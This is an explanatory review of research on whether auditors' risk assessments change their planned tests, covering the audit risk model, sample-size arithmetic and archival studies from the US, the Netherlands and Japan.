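# Evidence that auditors' risk assessments barely change how much they test

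## What auditors are told to do when risk rises, and how researchers test it

In a financial audit, independent accountants check a company's financial statements, which show what it owns, owes and earns. They then give a written opinion on whether the statements are free of material error, meaning error or fraud large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors rarely look at every transaction, so they judge where errors are likely, rate that risk, and plan their tests accordingly. Auditing standards require them to gather more or better evidence where they rate the risk higher.

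Auditors keep working papers, which record the risk assessments, plans, tests and results for each engagement (one audit of one client for one year). Researchers can use these files to check whether auditors test more when risk rises. They have done so in several countries since 1989, and many found that test plans follow the risk ratings only weakly. Anyone with more work to check than time to check it must also decide where to look hardest. This now includes people who review the output of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and running code).

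### What an audit program contains

An audit program is the written list of tests that auditors plan for an account or for a whole audit. Several of the studies concern accounts receivable, the money that customers owe the company. Suppose a manufacturer reports $1 million in accounts receivable. Some of the customers may not exist. Others may owe less than the books show, or may never pay, and some of the sales may belong to the following year. The program needs tests for each of these possibilities.

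The best-known test is the confirmation letter, in which the auditor writes directly to a customer to ask whether it owes the amount in the company's books. Under *AS 2310*, a standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for audits of US public companies, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider generally counts as more reliable than evidence from the company's own papers. A positive request asks the customer to reply in every case, and a blank form goes further by asking the customer to fill in the balance. A negative request is weaker because it asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees, so silence may mean that the customer agrees or that it never read the letter. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own. If a customer doesn't answer a positive request, the auditor follows up and, if that fails, looks for other evidence,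 such as a later payment or a shipping document.

The rest of the audit program tests what letters cannot establish. *Audit Programs and Audit Risk* (Fukukawa, Mock and Wright, 2006), a study of 235 clients of a Japanese audit firm, collected data on three other groups of receivables tests: tests of valuation (how much of the debt customers will pay), tests of whether the recorded sales were valid, and cutoff tests, which check whether sales near year-end are recorded in the right year. The auditors planned an average of 125 hours for receivables, out of 1,022 for the whole audit.

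### The four things an auditor can change

If the manufacturer's receivables look riskier this year, the auditor can change the nature, timing, extent and staffing of the tests. Nature is the kind of test. For example, the auditor can send a blank form instead of a letter that states the balance, or confirm the contract's terms as well as the amount. Timing is when the auditor tests. If letters go out in October for a December year end, new errors can enter the books in the following two months, so higher risk is a reason to test closer to the closing date. Extent is how much the auditor tests, such as 60 balances instead of 30. Staffing is who does the work, and the usual response to higher risk is to give more of it to managers and partners.

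Timing and staffing are easier to measure than the nature of the tests. Fukukawa and colleagues measured timing as the share of hours spent on year-end tests, and staffing as the share worked by partners and managers. They described nature as extremely difficult to define and measure. Earlier researchers had often just counted the tests, but the count doesn't change when an auditor replaces a weak test with a strong one.

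### The rule and the model behind it

The current US rule, in paragraph .09 of the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, is that auditors should "obtain more persuasive audit evidence the higher the auditor's assessment of risk." Paragraph .37 applies the same idea to substantive procedures, which test the figures directly rather than the client's controls. The evidence from these procedures must increase as assessed risk increases. The wording of paragraph .09 was already in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13*, which applied to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010, and it remained after the amendments on technology in audits published in the Federal Register (2024).

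International, Canadian and Chinese auditing standards have much the same requirement as the American ones (Luo, 2011, *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?*).

Three further provisions of AS 2301 affect what researchers should expect to find in audit files. Auditors must perform substantive procedures on every significant account, however low they assess control risk, so the programs for safe and risky clients will share many tests. The PCAOB also warns that doing more of a test does not address a risk if the test yields the wrong kind of evidence. For instance, sending more letters to customers already in the books will not reveal sales that the company never recorded. Auditors should also vary their tests unpredictably from year to year, for example by visiting different locations or testing without notice. A program that never changes is therefore hard to reconcile with the standard,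 even when the client's risk is constant.

Behind the rule lies the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines four kinds of risk. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that an account contains such an error before anyone considers the client's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, which belong to the client, but sets detection risk through the choice of tests. The auditor divides the acceptable level of audit risk by the product of inherent and control risk to get the highest detection risk that the tests may leave.

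An appendix to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, includes the multiplication of risks, with a caution that it is not a formula covering every factor. Multiplying treats the risks as separate judgments, which is a known weakness. In work published in 2000, the accounting professor Messier reported a significant positive correlation between auditors' ratings of inherent risk and of control risk.

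### A worked example

Take the $1 million of receivables and suppose that the auditor can tolerate an error of up to $50,000, a pair of figures that the PCAOB uses in the same standard. The account is 20 times the tolerable error. If the books overstate it by exactly $50,000, one dollar in 20 is wrong. An auditor who picks dollars at random and checks the balance that each belongs to has a 95% chance of missing the error on the first pick, and a chance of roughly e^(−n/20) of missing it on all of n picks. Setting that chance equal to the detection risk gives

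sample size = 20 × −ln(detection risk)

This is the formula that Derks (2023), in *Statistical Audit Sampling with R*, derives for an auditor who expects to find no errors. With acceptable audit risk at 5%, it gives these samples:

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Product | Detection risk allowed | Items to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% | 28 |
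| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 14 |

Halving the client's risk from the maximum cuts the sample only from 60 items to 46 (47 under Derks's practice of always rounding up), and cutting the risk by four fifths still leaves 28. Because the formula is logarithmic, each halving removes about 14 items, whatever the starting point. An auditor who follows the model perfectly will therefore change the sample less than proportionally over most of the scale, and more than proportionally only when the product of the two risks is below about 0.14. The model gives researchers no reason to expect testing to double whenever risk doubles.

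The rating scale can further limit how much the sample size changes with risk. In one of Derks's examples, an audit firm assigns low, medium and high risk values of 50%, 60% and 100%. With inherent risk at the maximum, raising control risk from low to medium to high would increase the sample here from 46 to 50 to 60.

The sample size an auditor needs also depends on the other tests of the same account. The PCAOB's appendix splits detection risk into the chance that analytical procedures (such as comparisons with last year's figures) and other tests miss an error, and the chance that the sample misses it. Suppose control risk is 0.5 and the other tests would miss a tolerable-sized error 30% of the time. The sample may then have a 33% chance of missing the error, which requires 22 items instead of the 46 needed without the other tests. Someone who counted only the confirmation letters might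 wrongly infer from the small sample that the auditor had ignored the risk.

Assuming no expected errors, on the other hand, may make the response look weaker than it is, because auditors often expect some errors in risky accounts. With a tolerable error rate of 3% and a 5% risk of missing a higher rate, the required sample in Derks's book is 100 items if the auditor expects no errors and 159 if the auditor expects one.

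### Level tests and change tests

Most of the evidence on whether auditors follow the rule comes from archival studies, which use records of real audits rather than experiments. In a level test, researchers compare clients to see whether the riskier ones get more or different testing. In a change test, they follow the same client over time to see whether testing changes when its assessed risk changes. Mock and Wright (1999), in *Are audit program plans risk-adjusted?*, posed both as explicit research questions, and Fukukawa and colleagues later did the same.

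Auditors can pass a level test but fail a change test. Suppose an audit firm fits each client's program to that client's risk in the first year, then copies the program every year after. For a while, the firm will test its risky clients more than its safe ones. But if the manufacturer then loses the employee who checks customers' credit, and control risk rises from 0.5 to 1, the firm will still test 46 items when it should test 60.

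Risky clients differ from safe ones in size, industry and much else, and in a level test those other differences can look like an effect of risk or hide a real one. A change test removes the influence of whatever is constant about a client, but it needs risk to change, and risk ratings often don't. If a client's risk stays the same, a repeated audit program is weak evidence of whether the auditor would have reacted to a change. Fukukawa and colleagues found that fewer than a third of their risk measures shifted significantly between 2001 and 2002, and they ran their change test on the 145 clients where at least one measure had moved by a large amount.

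Luo sums up the early researchers' findings as audit programs that are "too static", and Mock and Wright wrote that programs "change little over time". The term "sticky audit program" is slightly more specific. It means a program that stays largely the same from year to year even though assessed risk differs or changes. If a client's risk is stable, a stable program may be perfectly sensible, though some unpredictability is still required.

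### What a low R² can and cannot show

Many of these studies report their results as an adjusted R², the share of the variation in test plans that the risk measures account for. It is corrected for the number of measures used, because adding even a useless measure tends to push the uncorrected figure up. Adjusted R² measures how well risk predicts the plan. The size of auditors' reaction to risk is the slope, which is how many more items they test for each step up in assessed risk. In the Japanese study, adjusted R² was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Values of that size don't show that auditors barely react to risk, though readers often take them that way.

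The same R² can come from a strong or a weak reaction to risk. In a made-up example, auditors rate risk from 0 to 100 and add five items to the sample for every ten points. Their ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, close to the 21 that Fukukawa and colleagues found for both inherent and control risk. Risk alone then produces a standard deviation of 10 items in sample size. If everything else that affects sample size, such as the client's size and the partner's habits, produces a standard deviation of 20 items, R² is 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or 20%. If the auditors instead add only half an item for every ten points, and the other causes produce a standard deviation of 2 items, R² is still 20%, even though the reaction to risk is one tenth as large.

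R² can be low for several reasons even when auditors respond strongly to risk. If clients differ little in risk, risk explains less of the variation in the plans. With the original slope, cutting the standard deviation of the ratings to 10 points takes R² from 20% to about 6%. Large influences on the plans other than risk also lower R². Errors in recording the ratings lower the measured slope as well as R², and if those errors were as large as the true differences between clients, both figures would fall by half. Some errors are likely, since researchers seldom see the files. In Japan the audit firm's staff filled in the questionnaires, and on average only 74% of the answers for each item came directly from the working papers.

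A low R² is weak evidence of a sticky program by itself, especially in tests that compare changes from one year to the next, because risk ratings may change little. In the Japanese data, the year-to-year changes in inherent and control risk had a standard deviation of only about 4 points. Auditors who followed the same fixed rule of five items for every ten points would then vary their samples by just 2 items because of risk. If other causes moved the samples by 10 items from one year to the next, R² would be about 4%. A slope close to zero is much stronger evidence, provided that the ratings are reasonably accurate and that risk did vary.

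## The first working-paper studies in the United States and the Netherlands

Before researchers turned to audit files in 1989, much of the evidence on how auditors plan came from experiments, in which auditors did respond to risk. *Auditor Evidential Planning Judgments* (Wright and Mock, 1988) describes two examples from 1981. In one, Mock and Turner asked auditors to choose sample sizes for four tests of a client's revenue records. The auditors planned larger samples when the client's controls got worse, but the sample size in the original plan also pulled their answers towards it (anchoring). In the other, Joyce and Biddle found that auditors increased their samples substantially when controls got worse but were reluctant to reduce them when controls improved. In both experiments, auditors given the same information chose quite different amounts of testing.

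Wright and Mock looked more closely at this disagreement. They gave a long, realistic case about an appliance manufacturer to 21 auditors from three of the Big Eight, the largest audit firms of the time. The auditors had more than five years of experience on average, and most were supervisors or managers. Each had to divide 150 hours among three kinds of work on the manufacturer's inventory: analytical review (comparing figures with each other and with past years), physical observation of the stock, and detailed tests.

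Before dividing the hours, the auditors compared the criteria for good evidence two at a time, rating on a scale of one to nine how much more important one was than the other. They then compared the three kinds of work in the same way under each criterion. Eleven auditors used three criteria (the quality of the evidence, its quantity and its cost). The other ten used five, because the researchers had split quality into relevance, reliability and freedom from bias. The auditors largely agreed on which criteria mattered most. In the group with three criteria, quality came first, quantity second and cost a distant third. But they disagreed about which kind of work did best on each criterion and how to divide the hours, even though the researchers had supplied sample audit programs for each kind of work, which should have made the answers more alike. The firms chose participants by availability,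 so the sample was not random.

Everyone in this experiment read about the same client with strong controls, so risk did not vary. The result matters for studies of audit files because a level test compares clients whose audits were planned by different people. Disagreement between auditors can therefore lower adjusted R² even when each auditor responds to risk consistently. A change test avoids much of this problem if the same people plan both years' audits.

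### Which plans changed, and the reasons auditors gave

Jean Bedard (1989), in *An archival study of audit program planning*, gave several reasons to doubt that the experimental results would apply to real audits. In an experiment, auditors rarely lose anything by changing the plan. In real audits, anchoring might keep them close to the previous year's program. Auditors also told anecdotes about plans they called SALY, short for "same as last year".

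Bedard surveyed the working papers of actual audits to find out how and why auditors revised their plans for substantive tests. The plans were quite stable. When auditors cut tests, they most often cited strong internal controls and good results in past audits. Their reasons for adding tests were more varied.

Both common reasons for cuts fit the audit risk model. Strong controls lower control risk, and a history of clean results is some evidence that errors are unlikely. So auditors who reduced their testing usually gave a reason that was acceptable under the standards. However, whether a program is sticky depends on how often the auditor left it unchanged when the client's controls improved or its figures began to look odd, and the reasons for revisions don't show this.

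Bedard also found that auditors attributed few of the increases to analytical review, although one purpose of comparing figures in this way is to find accounts that need more attention. Bedard did not detect a relationship between revisions and previous adjusting entries, which are corrections to the client's books. If past errors led auditors to rethink their plans, the clients with more corrections should have had more revisions. According to Luo, inherent risk was not significantly associated with changes in the plans either.

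When auditors did change their plans, they changed the extent of testing more often than the other parts, according to *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing* (Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen, 2008), which cites Bedard's study and a later review. This would be expected if auditors treat the list of tests as given and adjust the sample sizes. A researcher who looked only at the list would therefore miss some of the auditors' response to risk.

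### Receivables at American clients

Mock and Wright next compared risk ratings and audit plans over two years in *An exploratory study of auditor evidential planning judgments* (1993). They separated risks that affect the whole engagement from risks specific to one account. According to Luo's summary, they found no significant association between the level of risk and the nature of the tests. The extent of testing was associated with the level of certain risks, especially the number of errors auditors had found in earlier years. But when risk changed from one year to the next, auditors did not adjust their plans in response.

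Mock and Wright's finding on past errors is compatible with Bedard's finding of no link between earlier corrections and revised programs, because Mock and Wright tested levels and Bedard tested changes. Both findings would occur if an auditor expanded the program after finding errors at a new client, then copied it every year. They would also occur if the program was right from the beginning and the client's risk stayed the same.

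Six years later, Mock and Wright repeated their study with a wider set of risks and what they considered better methods. They drew 74 manufacturing clients at random, 42 in general manufacturing and 32 in high technology, and took the risk ratings and the plans for accounts receivable from the working papers. This time they found associations between the plans and a few risks, both in the levels of those risks and in changes to them. One was management aggressiveness, roughly how far a client's managers push its accounting towards the results they want. Another was the inherent risk of an existence misstatement, the chance that the books include debts that no customer owes.

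The programs still changed little over time, and auditors did many of the same tests across a broad range of clients. The standards make some of this overlap unavoidable, and firms often start from a standard program. Mock and Wright concluded that auditors responded to risk more than earlier research had suggested, but found no strong relationship between client risks and audit programs.

### Where the 1993 and 1999 results differ

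Mock and Wright described the 1999 results as ones that "generally replicate prior research". This is true of the overall weakness of the relationship. The particular links are different, and in Luo's account they appear in different parts of the plan:

| Part of the plan | Mock and Wright, 1993 | Mock and Wright, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of tests | No significant link with the level of risk, and no response to changes | Linked with changes in some risks, including risks of particular kinds of error |
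| Extent of tests | Linked with the level of certain risks, mainly the number of past errors, but no response to changes | No significant link with risk ratings; tended to follow the previous year's extent |

The 1993 study found that mainly the amount of testing varied with risk, while the 1999 study found that the kind of testing did. If auditors had one settled way of responding to risk, two studies of similar audits should have found the same response.

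Part of the difference may come from the measures. Fukukawa and colleagues, a team that included both Mock and Wright, later explained that the 1999 study measured the nature of tests by the number of tests, and their extent by the hours planned for receivables as a share of the hours for the whole audit. The number of tests arguably reflects how much the auditor does as much as which tests the auditor chooses.

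Measuring the extent of testing as a share of total audit hours can miss a real response to risk. Suppose an auditor plans 125 hours for receivables out of 1,000 for the audit, then learns that the client's managers have become more aggressive. Aggressive managers could distort any account, so the auditor adds 20% to the hours for every account. Receivables now get 150 hours out of 1,200. The share is 12.5% in both plans, so the measure shows no change even though the auditor plans more work. The measure works better for a risk that affects receivables alone, since extra hours there would raise the share.

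The scale for industry conditions had a similar weakness. In the 1999 study it ran from rapid decline to rapid growth, with a stable industry in the middle. Fukukawa and colleagues pointed out that risk may be higher at both ends and split the scale in two for their own study. If auditors test more in both shrinking and booming industries, a straight line fitted through the original scale can be flat.

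Fukukawa and colleagues preferred the control risk rating that auditors make after testing the client's controls, because that rating should determine how much substantive work remains. They also added eight risk factors to those in the earlier studies, including cash flow, competition and managers' pay. Auditors in the 1990s may have responded to risks like these, but the earlier studies could not have detected it.

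Other flaws could create links where none exist. With many risk measures and several measures of the plan, some pairs will be correlated by chance. If researchers tested 20 risk measures against two features of the plan at the usual 5% significance level, they could expect two significant results out of 40 even if auditors ignored risk. Chance would produce roughly a handful of links that change from one study to the next, but so would small samples if auditors responded weakly to many different risks. The link with management aggressiveness is plausible on other grounds, but it would be more convincing if the 1993 study had found it too.

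Later writers have interpreted these two studies in opposite ways. Blay and colleagues cite both as evidence that the mix of audit procedures changes with risk, while Luo cites the 1993 and 1999 studies as evidence that assessed risk has little association with audit programs. Blay and colleagues also summarize a 1999 review by Bedard, Mock and Wright, which concluded that researchers had generally found no statistical relationship between preliminary risk ratings and the nature of the evidence. The review found limited evidence of a link between certain risks and the extent of testing, and very few studies of timing. It is the best guide because its authors had first-hand knowledge of the studies and treated a few significant links as limited evidence.

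### Eight clients of four Dutch firms

Quadackers, Mock and Maijoor (1996), in *Audit risk and audit programmes*, studied fewer audits in more depth. They used the documentation for eight clients of four Dutch audit firms and then interviewed the auditors. They recorded two types of risk assessment. The first covered risk factors, which are specific conditions such as turnover among managers or the quality of the client's internal audit department. The second covered the inherent and control risk ratings used in the audit risk model, each for an account or one of the client's claims about it.

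Audit programs differed substantially between clients and less from year to year. Risk factors also differed substantially between clients, while ratings of inherent and control risk differed somewhat less. Over time, the risk factors varied more than these ratings did.

This last result suggests that an audit program can fail to adjust either when the auditor turns facts about the client into a risk rating or when the auditor turns that rating into tests. Suppose that half of a client's senior managers leave. The auditor records this but keeps inherent risk at "medium", and so keeps the same program. The program still matches the rating, as the audit risk model requires, but the auditor has not responded to the departures. A study that compares programs only with inherent and control risk would miss this failure. However, the auditor may have judged correctly that the departures did not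 make errors in receivables more likely.

The auditors changed the program in only two of the eight engagements, and these were the two clients with the most changes in risk factors. There are 28 ways to pick two clients out of eight, so if the revisions had nothing to do with risk, the chance of this match would be 1 in 28, or a little under 4%. This is modest evidence that auditors do respond when enough changes at once. The result is consistent with a threshold, where auditors ignore one or two changes in a client's circumstances and revise the program only after several.

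The calculation probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers who examine eight files closely can find many patterns, so it is not surprising if one of them has odds of 1 in 28. Quadackers and colleagues also found that factors other than risk, such as a change in the audit team, influenced the planning. New team members may revise a program because they would have written it differently, as the disagreement among the 21 American auditors suggests. Only two programs were revised, so a single revision of this kind would remove half of the evidence.

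Luo groups the Dutch study with the American ones as showing little association between risk and audit programs. Fukukawa and colleagues describe it more accurately, reporting that both risk assessments and programs varied across clients but little over time. If neither changed much over time, the stable programs are weak evidence of how auditors would react to a larger change in risk. Quadackers and colleagues took an optimistic view of their own findings, arguing that the variation in both risk and programs gave auditors an opportunity to design audits that fit the risk.

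### What such small samples can detect

With eight clients, a correlation between risk and testing has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Risk would then have to account for about half of the variation in the plans, which is far more than anyone should expect when client size and the auditor's habits also matter. If the clients were a random sample, finding six unchanged programs out of eight would be compatible with a true share of unchanged programs anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

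The 74 clients in the 1999 study allow firmer conclusions, but mainly about levels of risk. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has an 80% chance of reaching significance if risk accounts for about 10% of the variation in plans, but only about a 50% chance if risk accounts for 5%. Responses to year-to-year changes in risk are even harder to detect. In the earlier example of auditors who always add five items for every ten points of risk, risk explained about 4% of the yearly changes in sample size. A study of 74 such auditors would miss the relationship about 60% of the time.

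Bedard, Mock and Wright, and Quadackers and colleagues all observed directly in audit files that audit programs rarely changed much. This finding does not depend on detecting a correlation, and it is the most reliable result of this early work. The claim that auditors failed to react when risk changed needs more evidence than these samples could provide.

The samples may also have been unrepresentative. Fukukawa and colleagues obtained usable answers for 82% of the clients they asked about, roughly twice the rate in earlier archival studies. When more than half of the files are missing, drawing the original sample at random offers less protection against bias. For instance, partners on troubled engagements might be too busy to reply, which would leave out the clients where a response to risk was most likely. The earlier data also came mostly from the United States, and Luo notes that researchers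 had concentrated on large audit firms.

These papers come from a smaller number of separate research teams. Mock and Wright wrote the 1993 and 1999 studies together, and Mock wrote the Dutch study with two others. Mock and Wright also wrote *Investigation of adaptability in evidential planning* (1994) with Janice DiPietro, on the same general question, for the University of Kansas Symposium on Auditing Problems. The symposium's *Proceedings* include a response by Norman Walker. Bedard's 1989 study is the main independent source, although Bedard wrote the 1999 review with Mock and Wright.

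When the same researchers use similar questions in several studies, they can compare the answers, but a weakness in the questions can also carry over. If counting tests makes auditors look less responsive than they are, a second study that counts tests will repeat the error and appear to confirm the first. Mock and Wright showed little sign of being attached to a particular answer, since in 1999 they reported a stronger response to risk than before. Still, evidence from other researchers using other measures should count for more than another study of the same kind. Some of that evidence was less discouraging, such as O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein's 1994 finding that audits of clients with higher inherent risk took more hours of junior and senior staff time.

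## Larger tests in Japan and China

The 2006 study by Fukukawa and colleagues covers accounts receivable audits for 235 clients of one Japanese audit firm in fiscal years 2001 and 2002. That is about three times as many clients as Mock and Wright had in 1999. Luo later gathered records of 2007 audits from ten smaller firms in China. In both countries, planned testing was only weakly related to auditors' risk assessments, much as in the American studies. The larger samples and fuller tables make it easier to see how weak the relationship was and how much the researchers' methods contributed to the result.

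### How the Japanese auditors described their plans

The researchers asked the firm to pick clients at regular intervals from its client list. The firm's staff filled in a form on which auditors rated most risks from 0 to 100, with 100 the riskiest. They rated specific conditions, such as weak cash flow or high turnover among managers, as well as inherent and control risk for receivables.

The form had a similar scale for the extent of each kind of test, from "less than normal scope" at 0, through "normal scope" at 50, to "greater than normal scope" at 100. The researchers therefore learned whether an auditor planned to send more letters than usual, but not how many. If "normal" meant the firm's usual practice, the average should have been close to 50. It was between 47 and 56 for four of the five measures, but 67 for confirmations measured by their amount in yen.

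Some auditors may have understood "normal" differently. Suppose an auditor always sends 60 letters for a risky manufacturer and 30 for a safe one. Each program is normal for its client, so the auditor could mark both at 50. A level test would then miss the difference in testing.

To measure the nature of the tests without counting them, Fukukawa and colleagues built a score for the persuasiveness of the evidence. They gave confirmations, whose evidence comes from outside the client, a weight of 3, valuation and validity tests a weight of 2, and cutoff tests a weight of 1. But they averaged valuation and validity before doubling the result, which makes the formula

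persuasiveness = 3 × confirmations + valuation + validity + cutoff

The score runs from 0 to 600, and a plan with every test at normal scope scores 300. Valuation and validity tests each count no more than cutoff tests, although the researchers considered them stronger. The score depends only on the extent of each test, so it doesn't change if an auditor switches from a letter that states the balance to a blank form. It had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of customers that auditors planned to write to, so it is largely another measure of that number. Most of the results held when the researchers tried other weights.

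### Riskier clients compared with safer ones

The table gives the main results for both years' plans. The last column is the average movement from 2001 to 2002, ignoring its direction.

| Part of the receivables plan | Adjusted R², level test | Adjusted R², change test | Average yearly movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations, by number of customers | 0.147 | 0.308 | 2.29 points out of 100 |
| Confirmations, by amount | 0.135 | 0.236 | 1.51 points out of 100 |
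| Valuation tests | 0.157 | 0.227 | 0.66 points out of 100 |
| Validity tests | 0.193 | 0.339 | 1.03 points out of 100 |
| Cutoff tests | 0.118 | 0.231 | 0.90 points out of 100 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.177 | 0.307 | 7.51 points out of 600 |
| Partners' and managers' share of hours | 0.151 | 0.142 | 4.51 percentage points |
| Share of hours around year end | 0.128 | 0.110 | 3.08 percentage points |

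In the level tests, risk measures accounted for between 12% and 19% of the variation in plans, and client size accounted for much of that. The researchers treated smaller clients as riskier, and total assets were significantly linked to seven of the nine plan features they tested (the ninth was receivables' share of all audit hours). But size is a fact about the client, and auditors might plan differently for small companies for reasons other than risk.

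The ratings in the audit risk model did worse. Inherent risk had a significant link with only one of the nine features, and control risk with two. Yet the ratings followed the facts about the client fairly well, with adjusted R² between 0.20 and 0.55. Auditors may have turned facts into ratings and then ignored the ratings, but the weak links could also arise because the researchers put the facts and the ratings into the same equations. If complicated receivables lead an auditor to raise inherent risk and therefore test more, the complexity may account for the extra testing in the equation, leaving nothing for the rating to explain.

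The published correlations also give an estimate of how strongly auditors reacted. The strongest correlation between a risk rating and a type of test was 0.256, between weak general controls (those that apply across the company) and validity tests. Given the spread of the two measures, a client whose controls were rated 10 points worse would have validity tests about 3 points further up the scale, and a client rated 70 instead of 20 would be about 16 points higher. This is a noticeable reaction, but the scale doesn't show how many more sales the auditor would check.

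Part of the adjusted R² is probably due to chance. The researchers used stepwise regression, in which a computer adds risk measures to an equation one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction enough. Their cutoff was an F value of 1, where F compares the improvement from a measure with the remaining error. A new measure raises adjusted R² exactly when its F value is above 1, so this rule kept any measure that raised adjusted R², even by chance.

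The researchers had about 32 candidate measures. If all of them were unrelated to the plans and to each other, roughly a third would still pass, and adjusted R² would be about 7% for 235 clients. This is only a rough guide because the real candidates were correlated with one another. But 7% is more than half of the lowest adjusted R² in the level tests and over a third of the highest.

### Changes from 2001 to 2002

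For the change test, Fukukawa and colleagues kept the 145 clients in the top quarter for size of change on at least one risk measure. Selecting clients this way is sound, although it raises R² without changing the slope.

Changes in risk explained 23% to 34% of the variation in how much auditors changed the extent of their tests, more than in the level regressions. Inherent risk was also a better predictor here, and its rating for the existence of the receivables was significantly related to four of the eight features in the table. With 145 clients and the same stepwise rule, chance alone would produce an adjusted R² of about 11%. The figures for confirmations and validity tests are well above that, but the figure for timing is no higher.

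The strongest link was between a change in the client's revenue and its confirmations. The form recorded revenue in only five bands, such as ¥10 billion to ¥100 billion, so a client's recorded revenue changed only when it moved into another band. Few clients are likely to have changed bands within a year, so a handful of unusual audits could account for much of this result.

The auditors hardly changed their plans. The average change in the extent of a test was between 0.66 and 2.29 points out of 100. Many plans stayed the same, but a few changed a lot, including one in which the auditor cut valuation tests by 60 points.

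The risk ratings hardly changed either. Inherent risk changed by about 1 point on average, and control risk, as rated after auditors had tested the controls, changed by 1.2. The plans seem to have changed about as much as the ratings that were supposed to drive them, though a point of risk isn't equivalent to a point of testing. Facts about the clients changed more, as they had at the eight Dutch clients. The average change was 11 points for the client's information systems, 9 for turnover among managers and 8 for cash flow.

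### When only the changed plans count

In a note, Fukukawa and colleagues report the change test again for only the clients whose plan had changed. This left 15 to 69 clients, depending on the part of the plan, or about 7% to 30% of those with data for both years. Among them, changes in risk accounted for 46% to 91% of the variation in the extent and persuasiveness of the tests. On its own, this result would suggest that auditors responded closely to risk.

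But this version leaves out every auditor who saw the risk change and left the plan unchanged. Suppose a firm has 200 clients. Risk rises by 10 points at 50 of them, falls by 10 points at another 50 and stays the same at the rest. The auditors revise only 20 plans, adding 10 points of testing at ten clients where risk rose and cutting 10 points at ten where it fell. Across all 200 clients, changes in risk account for 20% of the variation in plans. Among the 20 revised plans, they account for 100%, even though the auditors ignored 80 of the 100 changes in risk.

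The small number of clients makes the problem worse. The researchers used a stricter stepwise rule here, adding a measure only if it was significant at the 5% level. Even so, if an analyst tries 30 unrelated risk measures on 15 clients, the best one will typically explain about a third of the variation by chance. If another measure then explains a third of the rest by chance, the two together explain about 56%.

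Adjusted R² corrects for the two measures in the final equation but not for the 28 the computer tried and rejected. Adjusted R² would be about 48%, which is already within the range the researchers reported. With 69 clients, the best of 30 unrelated measures would typically account for only 7% or 8% of the variation, so luck matters much less. The note doesn't show which R² belongs to which number of clients.

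When the researchers analyzed the largest quarter of audits separately, adjusted R² rose to between 0.26 and 0.68. In the smallest quarter, it was between 0.30 and 0.52. They suggested that auditors may use different strategies for large and small engagements. The same caution applies here, because a quarter of the sample is only about 59 clients. With 32 unrelated measures and the original stepwise rule, chance alone would give an adjusted R² of around 0.3 in a sample that size. The middle half of the sample, with twice as many clients, gave results similar to those for the full sample.

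From the changed plans, the researchers concluded only that a change in planning often goes with a change in some risk assessment. This is believable and fits the earlier American and Dutch findings on revised programs. It does not show how often auditors failed to revise a plan when they should have.

Of the 145 Japanese clients with a marked change in risk, at most 69 had any change in persuasiveness, a score that changes whenever the extent of a test changes, unless two changes cancel out. So at least 76 probably had no change in the extent of any receivables test. Auditors may have been right to leave some of these plans unchanged, since one risk out of 30 can change without making errors in receivables more likely. They could also have changed the timing or staffing instead.

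### Replacing one test with another

Auditors may respond to risk by doing more of one test and less of another. To check for this, Fukukawa and colleagues repeated their analysis without assuming that higher risk always leads to more of every test. When control risk rose, auditors extended confirmations and reduced validity tests. They did the same when a client became less profitable, and also gave more of the work to partners and managers. When receivables grew as a share of the client's assets, auditors did more validity tests and sent confirmations to fewer customers.

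A count of tests would miss all of this. Suppose control risk rises, and the auditor raises confirmations from 50 to 60 on the scope scale and lowers validity tests from 50 to 40. The program still contains the same tests, and the total extent of testing is unchanged. But the persuasiveness score rises by 20 points, because confirmations are weighted more heavily than validity tests. Mock and Wright's 1999 measure would have shown no response to the higher risk.

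Replacing one test with another can be a good response if the new test suits the risk better. When auditors doubt the client's controls, it makes sense to rely more on evidence from its customers and less on its own records. The change can also leave some risks untested, because a customer who agrees with a balance hasn't necessarily confirmed that the sale belongs to this year or that they will pay.

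The researchers called these results exploratory. They had not predicted which tests would replace which, and with so many risks and tests, some pairs would appear to move in opposite directions by chance. Across clients, the tests tended to rise and fall together. The extent of validity tests had a correlation of 0.76 with the extent of cutoff tests and 0.28 with the number of customers confirmed. Thorough auditors apparently did more of every test, and any substitution happened within that pattern.

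### Was the Japanese firm typical?

Fukukawa and colleagues had reasons to expect a weaker response to risk in Japan than in the United States. Clients and investors rarely sued auditors, and companies relied heavily on a main bank that knew their finances well. In 2002, 11 years after the audit risk model entered Japan's auditing standards, the body that sets those standards recognized that auditors had not fully adopted the model in practice. Yet the adjusted R² values were similar to the American ones.

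A comparison with Australia also found that planned hours responded to risk to a similar degree in both countries, although auditors in the two samples rated risk differently and planned different numbers of hours. *Exploring the role of country and client type* (De Martinis, Fukukawa and Mock, 2011) studied one major firm in each country. The samples also differed in their mix of public-sector and private-sector clients, so a difference between countries could have canceled out a difference between types of client.

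Kim and Fukukawa (2012), in *Japan's Big 3 Firms' Response to Clients' Business Risk*, found that Japan's three largest audit firms all put more effort into clients with riskier businesses, but to different degrees. Two of the firms also charged such clients extra to cover possible losses. A study of one firm can therefore give a misleading picture of the profession, even within a single country.

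Results also depend on whether researchers look at the whole audit or a single account. Mock, Fukukawa and Wright (2011), in *Client Risk Factors and Audit Resource Allocation Decisions*, combined individual risks into broad groups for 228 clients of a Japanese firm. They found significant links between these groups and how auditors allocated resources. When the same team grouped risks for receivables in 2006, they generally found no link. Auditors could produce both results by adding effort to a risky audit as a whole while barely changing the receivables program.

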